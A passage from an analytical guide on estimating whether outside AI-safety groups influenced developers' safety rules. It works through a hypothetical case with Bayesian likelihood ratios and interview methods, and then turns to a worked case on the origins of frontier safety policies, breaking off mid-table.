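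Contribution analysis, John Mayne's method, is more of a routine for improving an explanation. Mayne usually set it out in six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect.
2. Write down how the group's work was supposed to produce the change, and what else might have produced it.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists.
4. Put together the case that the group contributed, and look for its weak points.
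5. Gather more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the case.

In Dunmore's case, the weak point is probably the link between the engineer who read the paper and the executives who voted, so the next week of work should go there. An evaluator who has written an explanation in step 2 may spend the other steps defending it, and a loose enough explanation can be revised indefinitely without being abandoned. One precaution is to write a second explanation, in which the August accident caused the rule, and spend as much time on it as on the first.

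For a single rule at one developer, process tracing with Mayne's routine is probably the best use of limited time, and Arts's questions are good for finding which claims need checking. Preference attainment is more useful to a funder comparing dozens of recommendations across several developers, because some errors in individual cases may cancel out.

### Whom to interview and how to ask

Dür warns that researchers often interview whoever is easiest to reach. In studies of the European Union, this usually means Commission officials in Brussels, who may benefit if one version of events is accepted. At an AI developer, it probably means press officers and the employees the outside group already knows.

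Former staff can often speak more freely, although confidentiality agreements may still bind them, and they may own shares or have a grudge. Rival groups know what else reached Kestle that spring and have a strong incentive to mention it. An evaluator should discount these groups' opinion of Dunmore but follow up their leads.

People who lost the argument inside Kestle are especially useful sources. A product manager who opposed the rule because it would delay launches will remember what the other side said and has no wish to flatter either Dunmore or the head of safety. But the manager may still blame outside pressure to suggest that the rule had no merit.

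It's better to open the interview by asking how the rule came about and letting the person finish. Opening with "Did Dunmore's proposal influence the rule?" would reveal what the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator can then ask when the interviewee first heard of the idea, who was against it, and what changed those people's minds. If Dunmore hasn't come up by then, the evaluator should note that. The evaluator can then mention Dunmore's proposal in a list with the accident, the contract and a few other outside papers. One of those papers could be from December, after Kestle adopted the rule. An interviewee who says that paper was important is guessing or being polite, and the evaluator should trust the rest of their answers less.

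Asking people "Would Kestle have done this anyway?" mostly produces opinions, while asking "What was on the testing team's schedule for the winter?" may produce an answer that a document can confirm. Asking them to rate a group's influence out of ten is also risky, because people avoid the ends of a scale and may give a three to a group that had no influence.

The evaluator should interview people separately, tell them who is paying for the work, and not reveal which answer the client would prefer. It is best to show documents only at the end of each interview. Someone who remembers the idea coming up in June may recall more after seeing a draft of it from February, but the evaluator should keep the original answer as well.

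### Why a real channel may leave no record

This kind of search can fail even when an outside group had a large effect. In describing how it protects confidential information, METR lists six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding as well as unreleased models. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know which developer it comes from. They give it a codename such as "playful-panda" and call its developer the "playful-panda lab". METR warns staff that sensitive names in calendar entries might appear on a meeting room's display, and tells them not to comment on developers on the basis of nonpublic information.

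METR would get much less access without such rules. But an evaluator who obtained METR's calendar might not be able to tell which company a meeting concerned, and its staff would often be right not to tell them.

Developers' employees have their own reasons to avoid leaving records. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

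OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. But Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

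Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published on October 8. They write that they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They say that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies of the time, which is a weaker claim than saying that he followed them.

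Everyone involved has interests to protect. OpenAI may be withholding details for legal reasons, to respect the employees' privacy, or because the details would look weak. Korbak's account is specific, but no published document confirms it, and even if true, it wouldn't explain Wang's dismissal. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed any of them.

An evaluator studying METR's influence doesn't need to settle the dispute, because it affects the evidence either way. Suppose that in August a question from METR led Korbak to suggest a fix, and a colleague made it. The only traces might be Korbak's memory and some messages he presumably can no longer open. The colleague is still at OpenAI, where, according to Korbak and colleagues, people are now afraid to speak and to work as they used to. That colleague has little reason to tell a stranger that the fix began with METR.

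Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That hadn't happened by mid-November, when OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. Korbak and colleagues asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. Such rules would also help evaluators, because people are more willing to write down contacts they know the company allows.

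Until such rules exist, an evaluator shouldn't ask current employees for confidential documents, and should be careful about publishing details that could identify those employees. Asking them about documents that are already public is safer.

### The evaluator's own ties

An evaluator may have as much at stake as the people they interview. The careers of the three former OpenAI employees show how small the field of AI safety is. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now has its own agreement to assess OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps fund METR. Anyone who knows enough to evaluate a claim about these organizations has probably worked with some of the people involved or hopes to.

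Funding creates similar ties. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so the people best placed to judge its influence may well share a donor with it. If the foundation that supports Dunmore also pays the evaluator, a finding that Dunmore changed nothing will disappoint the person who decides on the evaluator's next contract. A foundation that evaluates its own grantee is also judging its decision to make the grant.

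It isn't always obvious which way a tie will bias an evaluator. One who owns shares in Kestle gains when the company looks good, but could exaggerate either its originality or how much outside scrutiny it accepts. A friend of Dunmore's director may be too generous, or too harsh in order to look impartial. Old grievances, such as a rejected job application, also count as ties.

Dependence on access is harder to avoid, since the best documents belong to the developer. In a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face investigation, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the work done by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. According to the letter, OpenAI allowed them data on only one week of the agents' operation. Kestle could similarly hand over emails from October, when its staff were refining the rule, and withhold those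 from June, when they were deciding whether to have one. The evaluator should state which months were missing, and should remember that hoping for more files next year is a reason to go easy on Kestle now.

Disclosing a tie lets readers allow for it but doesn't remove its effect. Writing down a rough estimate of Dunmore's influence before the first interview is more useful, because the evaluator then has to give a reason for any later change. A second person with different ties can also read the same documents without seeing the first evaluator's conclusion.

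Cotra's argument for publishing evidence applies here, so the evaluator should release the timeline, the interview questions and the number of people who declined to talk. Some conflicts of interest are too strong for these measures to correct. Someone who owns shares in Kestle or is applying for a job at Dunmore, for example, should leave the evaluation to somebody else.

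## Combining the accounts and estimating the effect

After the searches and interviews, an evaluator of Kestle's testing rule has Dunmore's letter, Kestle's blog post, a timeline and perhaps one or two internal documents. Taking the midpoint between the two accounts won't work, because one may be further off than the other, or both may be off in the same direction.

Splitting the difference also rewards whoever exaggerates more. If Kestle implies that Dunmore made no difference, and Dunmore rewrites its letter to claim two years instead of one, the midpoint doubles, although nobody has learned anything new about Kestle. In the laboratory experiment in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson had several informed people send messages to someone who knew less. The receivers could in theory have worked out the whole truth by comparing the messages, but the senders exaggerated,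 and the receivers, who used a variety of rules of thumb, usually learned only part of it.

A more useful question is how likely each party would have been to write its account if Dunmore had made a difference, and how likely if Dunmore had not.

### The calculation

The evaluator first needs a claim that is either true or false, in this case that without Dunmore's March paper, Kestle would have adopted its rule later or not at all. The alternative is that Kestle would have adopted it by November anyway. The alternative cannot be "The August accident caused the rule", because the accident and the paper could both have been necessary. Collier (2011), an article on process tracing, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but they can also coincide or include one another, as noted in a 2019 addendum. Because explanations can overlap in this way, the probabilities for several groups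 that pressed for one rule can add up to more than 100 percent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 30 percent means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are illustrative.

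1. Before reading either account, the evaluator gives the claim a 30 percent chance, which is odds of 0.43.
2. Dunmore claims credit. A group like Dunmore would do so 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.8, and the odds rise to 0.77.
3. Kestle doesn't mention Dunmore. A developer would stay silent 60 percent of the time if the claim were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.67, and the odds fall to 0.51, or a probability of about 34 percent.

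The same calculation works with counts of cases. Out of 1,000 rules like Kestle's, the outside group made a difference to 300. It claims credit for 270 of those, and the developer stays silent on 162 of the 270. The group also claims credit for 350 of the other 700, and the developer stays silent on 315 of those. An evaluator would therefore see the group claim credit and the developer stay silent in 477 cases, and the group deserves the credit in 162 of them, or 34 percent.

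So after reading two confident accounts, the evaluator has moved from 30 percent to 34.

Suppose the evaluator finds a June memo from Kestle's head of testing, who writes that tests before internal use aren't on this year's schedule and asks to add them because of Dunmore's paper. Such a memo might turn up in half of the cases where the claim is true and 5 percent of those where it is false, since somebody else might have been about to ask for the same thing. That ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 84 percent. If the evaluator had full access to Kestle's files and found no such memo, the ratio would be 50 to 95, and the probability would drop to 21 percent.

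Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| What changes | Claim and silence only | With the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 84% |
| The starting probability is 10% | 12% | 57% |
| The starting probability is 50% | 55% | 92% |
| The group claims 80% of changes it didn't affect, instead of 50% | 24% | 76% |
| The group claims only 20% of them | 56% | 93% |
| The developer is silent about only 30% of real influence, instead of 60% | 20% | 72% |
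| The memo has a ratio of 3 instead of 10 | 34% | 61% |

The result depends heavily on the starting probability and on how often the group claims credit for changes it didn't affect. It hardly depends on how often the group claims credit for changes it did affect. Moving that figure from 90 percent to 80 or 100 percent gives a result between 31 and 36 percent.

An evaluator can sometimes measure directly how often a group claims credit for safety measures it didn't cause. A group can't have caused a measure that was in place before the group proposed it. If the evaluator finds ten such measures for Dunmore, and Dunmore has taken credit for five of them, then 50 percent is a reasonable estimate of its rate of false claims.

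### Correcting for reported successes

The group's overall record can provide the starting probability. Suppose Dunmore made 40 recommendations in a year, and its annual report describes six that developers adopted. Suppose also that developers adopt about 10 percent of comparable ideas that nobody presses on them. They would then have adopted about four of the 40 without Dunmore, so Dunmore caused about two of the six adoptions, though the count alone isn't enough to identify which ones. One third is therefore a sensible starting probability that Dunmore caused any one of the six, before looking at the evidence about it.

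Even that excess may be luck. If each recommendation had an independent 10 percent chance of adoption, a group with no influence would still see six or more adopted about one time in five.

The comparison rate is much harder to find than the other two numbers, because ideas that nobody presses tend to leave few traces. At 5 percent the excess would be 4, and at 15 percent it would be zero, so the estimate of Dunmore's effect depends on a difference that few people could detect. Dunmore also doesn't choose its recommendations at random. If it picks ideas that developers already half like, the true comparison rate is above 10 percent, and if it picks ones they resist, the rate is below. Developers can do some of the selecting too. OpenAI acted on half of the gpt-oss recommendations, but it had asked only for ones it could carry out quickly. The right comparison would be with other ideas that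 were as quick to carry out, and OpenAI might well have adopted many of those unprompted.

The evaluator could compare Dunmore's proposals with those in academic papers whose authors never contacted a developer, or compare the developers Dunmore approached with those it didn't. Developers it never approached may copy a rule from one it did, which would make Dunmore look less effective than it was. The evaluator should count adoptions over a short period, because if Dunmore brings every rule forward by six months, most of its effect will disappear from a five-year count. Whoever decides whether a developer "adopted" an idea shouldn't know which ideas Dunmore pushed for.

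A group can spare its donors some of this work by publishing the full list of its recommendations before it knows the results. Publishing a single demand in advance is less convincing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a persuader who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only the results that help. If the audience is unsure enough how many more the persuader could run, and selective reporting would help the persuader, the persuader does worse than one who could rule out selective reporting. Dunmore is in this position if it announces one campaign and its donors suspect it ran thirty others. So an honest group has its own reason to show donors everything it tried.

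### When an interested statement still informs

Dunmore's letter took little effort to write, and Dunmore's donors can't easily check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants something slightly different. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The messages can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

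Suppose Dunmore brought the rule forward by between zero and twelve months, with every value equally likely, and wants its donor to believe the figure is one month higher than it is. An exact figure would be useless, because Dunmore would add a month, the donor would learn to subtract it, and Dunmore would start adding two. But Dunmore can credibly say "a little" or "a lot" if the donor takes these to mean zero to four months and four to twelve. The donor's best estimates are then two months and eight. If the true figure is four, Dunmore wants the donor to believe five, which is equally far from two and eight. Below four it prefers to say "a little," and above four "a lot," so it has no reason to lie. If Dunmore wanted to add three months or more, even these two answers would not be credible, and the donor would learn nothing from the letter.

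A donor should therefore treat "we brought this forward by seven months" as meaning "we think we had a fairly large effect." Even that may give the group too much credit, since many groups want the largest grant they can get, whatever their effect was. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extreme cases. When the sender and receiver of a message want the same thing, the sender can reveal the whole truth, and when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

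Dunmore's letter still deserves a ratio above 1 because lying carries some risk, since the donor might call Kestle. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a party can withhold information but can't lie. Dunmore can move its letter toward verifiable disclosure by naming the engineer who read the paper and the month they read it, because a false claim that specific would be easy to expose.

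Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, discusses persuasion in markets. For example, a furnace salesman might show a customer a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A customer who knows the salesman has other charts should assume they are less flattering. If every customer reasons this way, a seller with fairly good figures has to show them, or customers will assume they are bad. Only the seller with the worst figures gains nothing by showing them. Similarly, if Kestle had a February draft that proved the rule was its own idea, it would probably produce the draft when challenged.

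This reasoning fails when the audience can't tell whether a party has the evidence or is free to release it. Dunmore may have a grateful email from Kestle that a confidentiality agreement prevents it from showing. People also draw the inference less often than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Donors get almost no such feedback, because they read one report a year and never find out which claims were true.

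It therefore helps to ask for a document that very likely exists. Kestle's executives presumably read something before they voted on the rule. If Kestle refuses to show that document to an evaluator who has offered to keep it confidential, the refusal is better evidence about Dunmore's influence than Dunmore's absence from a blog post.

### Four patterns of claim and credit

Kestle might instead have named Dunmore as a reason for the rule, and Dunmore might have said nothing. With the same figures as before, developers give such credit in 40 percent of true cases and 10 percent of false ones, a ratio of 4. A testing partner bound by confidentiality will claim credit less often than a campaign group, say in 30 percent of true cases and 20 percent of false ones. Starting from 30 percent each time, the patterns give these results:

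| Pattern | What it suggests | Campaign group | Testing partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group claims, developer credits | Real influence, or a partnership that both want to advertise | 76% | 72% |
| Group claims, developer is silent | An overclaim or a homegrown account, with little to choose between them | 34% | 30% |
| Group is silent, developer credits | For a campaigner, a courtesy or a legitimacy claim; for a testing partner, quite possibly real influence | 26% | 60% |
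| Both are silent | Usually no influence, though private advice would look the same | 5% | 20% |

The type of outside group matters most when the group says nothing about its role in a change. Campaigners rarely pass up credit they could defend, so if a developer thanks a campaigner who doesn't claim credit, the thanks are probably weak evidence that the campaigner influenced the change.

The last row is awkward for funders, who won't investigate every unclaimed change. But if a testing partner helped cause a fifth of the unclaimed changes in areas close to its work, a funder who pays only for claimed influence will consistently undervalue such groups. Checking a few unclaimed changes at random would give some idea of how many these groups influenced.

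### Statements that count only once

The 76 percent in the first row is valid only if Dunmore and Kestle wrote independently. If they issued a joint announcement, or if each approved the other's wording, multiplying the two ratios counts the same evidence twice. The evaluator should instead estimate how likely the announcement as a whole would be if the group had made a difference and if it hadn't. Suppose those probabilities are 40 percent and 20 percent, with the second as high as 20 because both the developer and the group like the publicity. The ratio is then 2, and the result is 46 percent.

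Interviews can have the same problem. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, imagines weak pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of turning up if a claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. One piece raises an evaluator's confidence in the claim from 50 percent to 60. Six independent pieces raise it to 92 percent, and ten to more than 98. But if ten Kestle employees all learned how the rule came about from the head of safety's blog post, interviewing all ten adds little to interviewing one, and the evaluator's confidence should stay at about 60 percent.

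Befani adds that people may be more likely to agree on a story in advance when it is false. If Dunmore did change the rule, nobody at Kestle needs to coordinate, and their accounts will differ in the usual small ways. Ten nearly identical accounts might therefore be weaker evidence than ten that differ slightly.

Silence can also have a shared cause. If one agreement prevents both Dunmore and Kestle from discussing their work, their silence is a single piece of evidence, and the 20 percent in the last row is too low. In principle, an evaluator can handle any such link by asking how likely the second statement is given the first. Befani has found this mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because the estimates may change with the order in which the evaluator considers the evidence. Bundling everything from one source and giving the bundle a single ratio is usually better.

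### Van Evera's tests as ratios

Political scientists who use process tracing often sort evidence with four tests from Stephen Van Evera. Failing a hoop test rules out a claim, but passing one does little to confirm it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence only slightly weakens the claim. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favors one explanation without settling the question.

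Each of the four names roughly describes a pair of likelihood ratios. Befani gives numbers for three of them, using an example in which one organization's publication may have influenced another's strategy. The table applies those numbers to Dunmore and adds an invented doubly decisive test.

| Test | Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
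| Hoop | The rule broadly resembles Dunmore's proposal | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | Long passages match Dunmore's text | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |
| Straw in the wind | Dunmore had sent Kestle confidential drafts | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 0.35 |
| Doubly decisive | Minutes of the executives' vote give Dunmore's paper as the reason | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

The names of the tests can mislead readers about how strong the evidence is. The shared drafts are only a straw-in-the-wind test, but finding them supports the claim more than twice as strongly as passing the hoop test, which requires only a broad resemblance between the rule and the proposal. Outside groups often offer this resemblance as their main proof, yet it is the weakest evidence in the table, because half of the rules that owe nothing to a proposal would resemble it anyway. The hoop test is useful because a lack of resemblance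 would nearly rule out the claim.

The ratios also depend on how the evaluator obtained the evidence. Matching text in two documents is unlikely to be a coincidence, but if someone compares Kestle's rule with 300 papers by outside groups, a match with at least one of them is much less surprising. The chance of a coincidence could rise from 5 percent to 30 percent, which would cut the ratio from 10 to less than 2. The same applies if Dunmore's friend at Kestle looked through hundreds of memos and sent only the best one.

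### From a probability to months

An evaluator's result of 84 percent is the chance that Dunmore made some difference to the rule. It doesn't show how large the difference was, so the evaluator can't report that Dunmore was 84 percent responsible. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, warns that the method can't estimate an intervention's net effect. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* also aims to increase confidence that there was an impact, without trying to measure it.

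The evaluator therefore also needs to estimate how much later the rule would have come without Dunmore, if the claim is true. The testing team's schedule, the start date in the customer's contract, and the dates when other developers adopted similar rules may help. Suppose the estimate is six months. With only the letter and the blog post, Dunmore's expected effect is 34 percent of six months, or about two months. Adding the memo raises it to about five months.

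Two months is an average, and it is probably not what happened. The six months might also be an average, of an 80 percent chance of a three-month delay and a 20 percent chance of an eighteen-month delay. In that case there is a 66 percent chance that Dunmore had no effect, a 27 percent chance that it gained three months, and a 7 percent chance that it gained eighteen months. A funder with fifty grants can work with the average, but a journalist writing about this one rule should report the separate probabilities.

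The evaluator can also convert months into a number of tested models. If Kestle puts a new model into internal use every two months, Dunmore's two months equal about one more tested model.

The evaluator next adjusts for the quality of the design. Kestle left out the four-week wait for outside comment. If the evaluator judges that the tests do three-quarters as much good without it, two months of Kestle's rule count as a month and a half of Dunmore's proposal.

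Dunmore may also have improved the design of a rule that Kestle would have adopted anyway. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the published summary came from Dunmore, that the summary is worth a quarter as much as the tests, and that the rule will last 24 months. Multiplying these gives the equivalent of 2.4 months of testing. This is slightly more than Dunmore gained by bringing the tests forward, because even a small improvement adds value for as long as the rule lasts.

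It can also disappear. If Kestle stops publishing summaries after six months, the 2.4 months shrink to 0.6, whereas the gain from the earlier start can't be lost once those months have passed. An evaluator working soon after the announcement will have to guess how long the rule will last, and should revisit the estimate a year or two later.

The estimate should also count harm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Dunmore's milder proposal displaced a stricter draft that would have done 50 percent more good. Over 24 months, the expected loss is 1.2 months (0.10 × 0.50 × 24).

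### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A skeptic can fairly object that most of these numbers are the evaluator's guesses, and that multiplying them only makes them look like measurements. Befani acknowledges that some evaluators are uneasy about using figures at all.

The inputs are rough. Suppose the starting probability could be anywhere from 15 to 45 percent, the ratio for Dunmore's claim from 1.2 to 3, and the ratio for Kestle's silence from 0.5 to 0.9. If every error runs in the same direction, the 34 percent estimate could fall to 10 percent or rise to 69 percent. An evaluator should publish that range and call the central figure "about a third," since the skeptic would be right to object to "34 percent" alone.

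But an evaluator who avoids numbers still has to make the same judgments. "Dunmore probably played some role" also depends on how often the evaluator thinks groups like Dunmore claim credit they haven't earned, and readers can't challenge that view if the evaluator never states it. If Kestle's staff think Dunmore claims everything it can, they can argue for 80 percent instead of 50, and anyone can see the answer falls from 34 percent to 24.

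Describing evidence only in words can also hide how much a conclusion depends on the evaluator's assumptions. In one of Befani's examples, a claim passes a smoking gun test but fails a hoop test, which most people would call mixed evidence. With one set of plausible numbers, the two results cancel out and leave the claim's probability at 50 percent. With slightly different numbers that fit the same two labels, it falls to 13 percent. The arithmetic is fragile, but an evaluator who wrote only "the evidence is mixed" would not have noticed that.

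*Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) combined the two methods to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) took a published study of taxes on economic elites and replaced its process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities. The calculations quickly become tedious, so it makes sense to reserve them for the few pieces of evidence that could change the conclusion.

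A rough estimate can be enough to judge whether a grant was worthwhile. Suppose Dunmore's grant cost $300,000 and the funder would pay $100,000 for each month of earlier testing. The grant was worthwhile if Dunmore's expected effect was at least three months, which requires at least a 50 percent probability that it brought the rule forward by six months. But the estimated range of 10 to 69 percent includes that threshold, so the letter and the blog post can't settle the question. Spending a week looking for the June memo would be more useful than rereading them.

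### Signs that an evaluation has gone wrong

A report should worry its reader if every piece of evidence supports the client's claim. Befani treats this as a reason to ask what is missing, because a real search for evidence usually turns up something inconvenient. Readers should also be suspicious if the evaluator thinks hardly any of the evidence would exist if the claim were false, because an evaluator who wants a claim to be true tends to forget other ways the evidence could have arisen, such as through a similar paper from a rival group.

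How much work the evaluator put into each explanation is another clue. If the evaluator interviewed nine people about Dunmore's paper and spent an afternoon on the August accident, the accident will look like a minor cause even if it wasn't.

Sometimes the claim gets weaker during the evaluation. It begins as "Kestle adopted the rule because of our paper," but the June emails don't support that, and by the final report the claim is that Dunmore "helped to shape the conversation." Almost nothing could disprove the second claim, so the evaluator should report that the evidence didn't support the first.

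Readers can also use the numbers to spot problems in an evaluation. An evaluator who chose the ratios after reading the documents may have worked backward from a conclusion. If the probability was 70 percent both before and after the search, either the search found nothing useful or the evaluator wasn't willing to change their mind. If a second evaluator gets 30 percent from the same documents that led the first to 80, the funder should find out which ratio the two evaluators disagree about before deciding on the next grant.

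## A worked case: who is responsible for frontier safety policies

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published frontier safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them, METR wrote that the concept was "initially introduced by METR in 2023" and that the first policy followed as a pilot that September.

Strictly, METR claims only that it had the idea. But a donor could easily take this claim to mean that METR also shaped the policies' content, or that so many companies adopted them because of METR. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, and METR's case is much stronger for having had the idea than for having caused so many companies to adopt it.

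### The dated record

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals, later renamed METR, publishes its proposal for responsible scaling policies |
| October 26, 2023 | OpenAI says in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
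| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes that framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| Later in May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agree to publish such policies |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause |

The idea behind the proposal had evidently reached Anthropic in private before either side published anything. Anthropic (2023) wrote in its policy that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals," and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. Publication dates alone would make METR's claim look false, because Anthropic's policy came out a week before the proposal.

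ARC Evals claimed less for itself in 2023 than METR did in 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it wrote that it had been consulting with several parties, and a footnote cited statements about responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British technology secretary and Anthropic. It thanked the many people who had worked on similar ideas and credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ARC Evals was still part of, so a donor who credits METR with the idea is partly crediting the founder of its former parent organization.

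### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave credit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has no acknowledgements section. It recognizes unnamed "other organizations" for publishing responsible scaling policies, and the link on those words goes to ARC Evals' proposal rather than Anthropic's policy. The text itself never names ARC Evals. OpenAI later thanked "external researchers and industry peers" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, again without naming them.

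Google DeepMind was more generous with credit. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it named the eight employees who developed the policy and thanked METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling." The first footnote links to pages by the UK government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), describes the framework as building on Google DeepMind's own research and following an "emerging approach," but doesn't mention METR. An evaluator who read only the launch post would have thought Google DeepMind developed the framework without outside help.

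Anthropic's account has changed the most. When it released the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) named no outside originator. It wrote that its own policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months," though Google DeepMind's came eight months later. Anthropic didn't have to hide anything to change its account, since the 2023 documents are still public. But a journalist who started from the 2026 announcement would think the history began with Anthropic.

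### Rival causes

OpenAI has the best case for having developed its framework independently. In its update for the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) said that it and Microsoft already ran a Deployment Safety Board, which had reviewed GPT-4 and had some features of a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI planned to use lessons from that review in its framework. But this board considered only whether to deploy a model, while the framework also restricts further development, as ARC Evals had proposed. The Deployment Safety Board may therefore explain only part of the framework.

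OpenAI also said it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model's capabilities can rise sharply without much increase in scale. But ARC Evals had defined scaling broadly enough to include better tools and fine-tuning, so the different name isn't good evidence of a different idea.

Google DeepMind researchers had already written about an "early warning system" for new AI risks, and the company's framework links to that article. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the tiers of its policy, loosely on US biosafety levels. It developed its security measures with researchers who were writing a RAND report on protecting model weights. No public document shows that Anthropic was planning such a policy before it heard of ARC Evals' idea.

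Governments were pressing for something similar. Anthropic's first policy also credits emerging proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Before its summit at Bletchley in the autumn of 2023, the British government asked companies for their safety policies. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it praised the government for advocating such protocols and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one. It then wrote, "This motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" could refer to the British advocacy or to Anthropic's own wish. Anthropic was also writing to the government it was praising, so the sentence is weak evidence either way.

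The evidence of government influence on timing is stronger for the other two companies. OpenAI announced its framework in an update written for the summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that Google DeepMind would discuss its framework in Seoul the following week. Google DeepMind also used the British term, "responsible capability scaling."

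British pressure may not have been a separate cause, though. An unofficial copy of the UK government's paper, *Responsible capability scaling*, calls the approach "an emerging framework," which suggests officials took it from someone else. If they took it from ARC Evals (now METR), the government was one of the routes by which ARC Evals influenced the companies. An evaluator who subtracted the government's share of the credit from METR's would then be subtracting part of METR's own effect.

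The Seoul commitments can't have prompted the first three policies, because those were already public. OpenAI nevertheless cited its December 2023 framework in its *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), a report on what it had done about its promises at Bletchley and Seoul. A company can reasonably use existing work to satisfy a promise, but that doesn't mean the promise produced the work.

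Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies also share details that the two companies are unlikely to have chosen independently. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute," a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Both built in a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests. Google DeepMind may have copied Anthropic, or both may have used a guide with sample wording that ARC Evals had published.

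### People on both sides

The line between insiders and outsiders is less clear here than at Kestle. A forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, lists Christiano among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy. When Anthropic credited Christiano's framework, it was crediting someone with a formal role in its own governance, which was easier than crediting a stranger would have been.

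Holden Karnofsky has worked on safety policies with both METR and Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that in 2023 he collaborated with METR "to develop and pitch the basic idea." He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined the company in January 2025, and led the work on the third version. His account supports METR's claim, since people don't usually pitch an idea to a company that already has it. But he helped develop the idea himself, and he doesn't say in that passage which companies heard the pitch or how they responded.

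### Separate estimates for three developers

The claim to test is that without ARC Evals' work, a developer would have published its first policy later or not at all. Indirect influence counts too, such as one company copying another. A starting probability of 30 percent seems reasonable for all three companies, because the White House commitments and the British summit were already pushing them toward similar policies. The evidence then changes the odds according to Bayes' rule. Every number in the table is a judgment that readers can replace with their own.

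| Developer | Evidence, with assumed likelihood ratio | Probability | Delay without ARC Evals, if the claim is true | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
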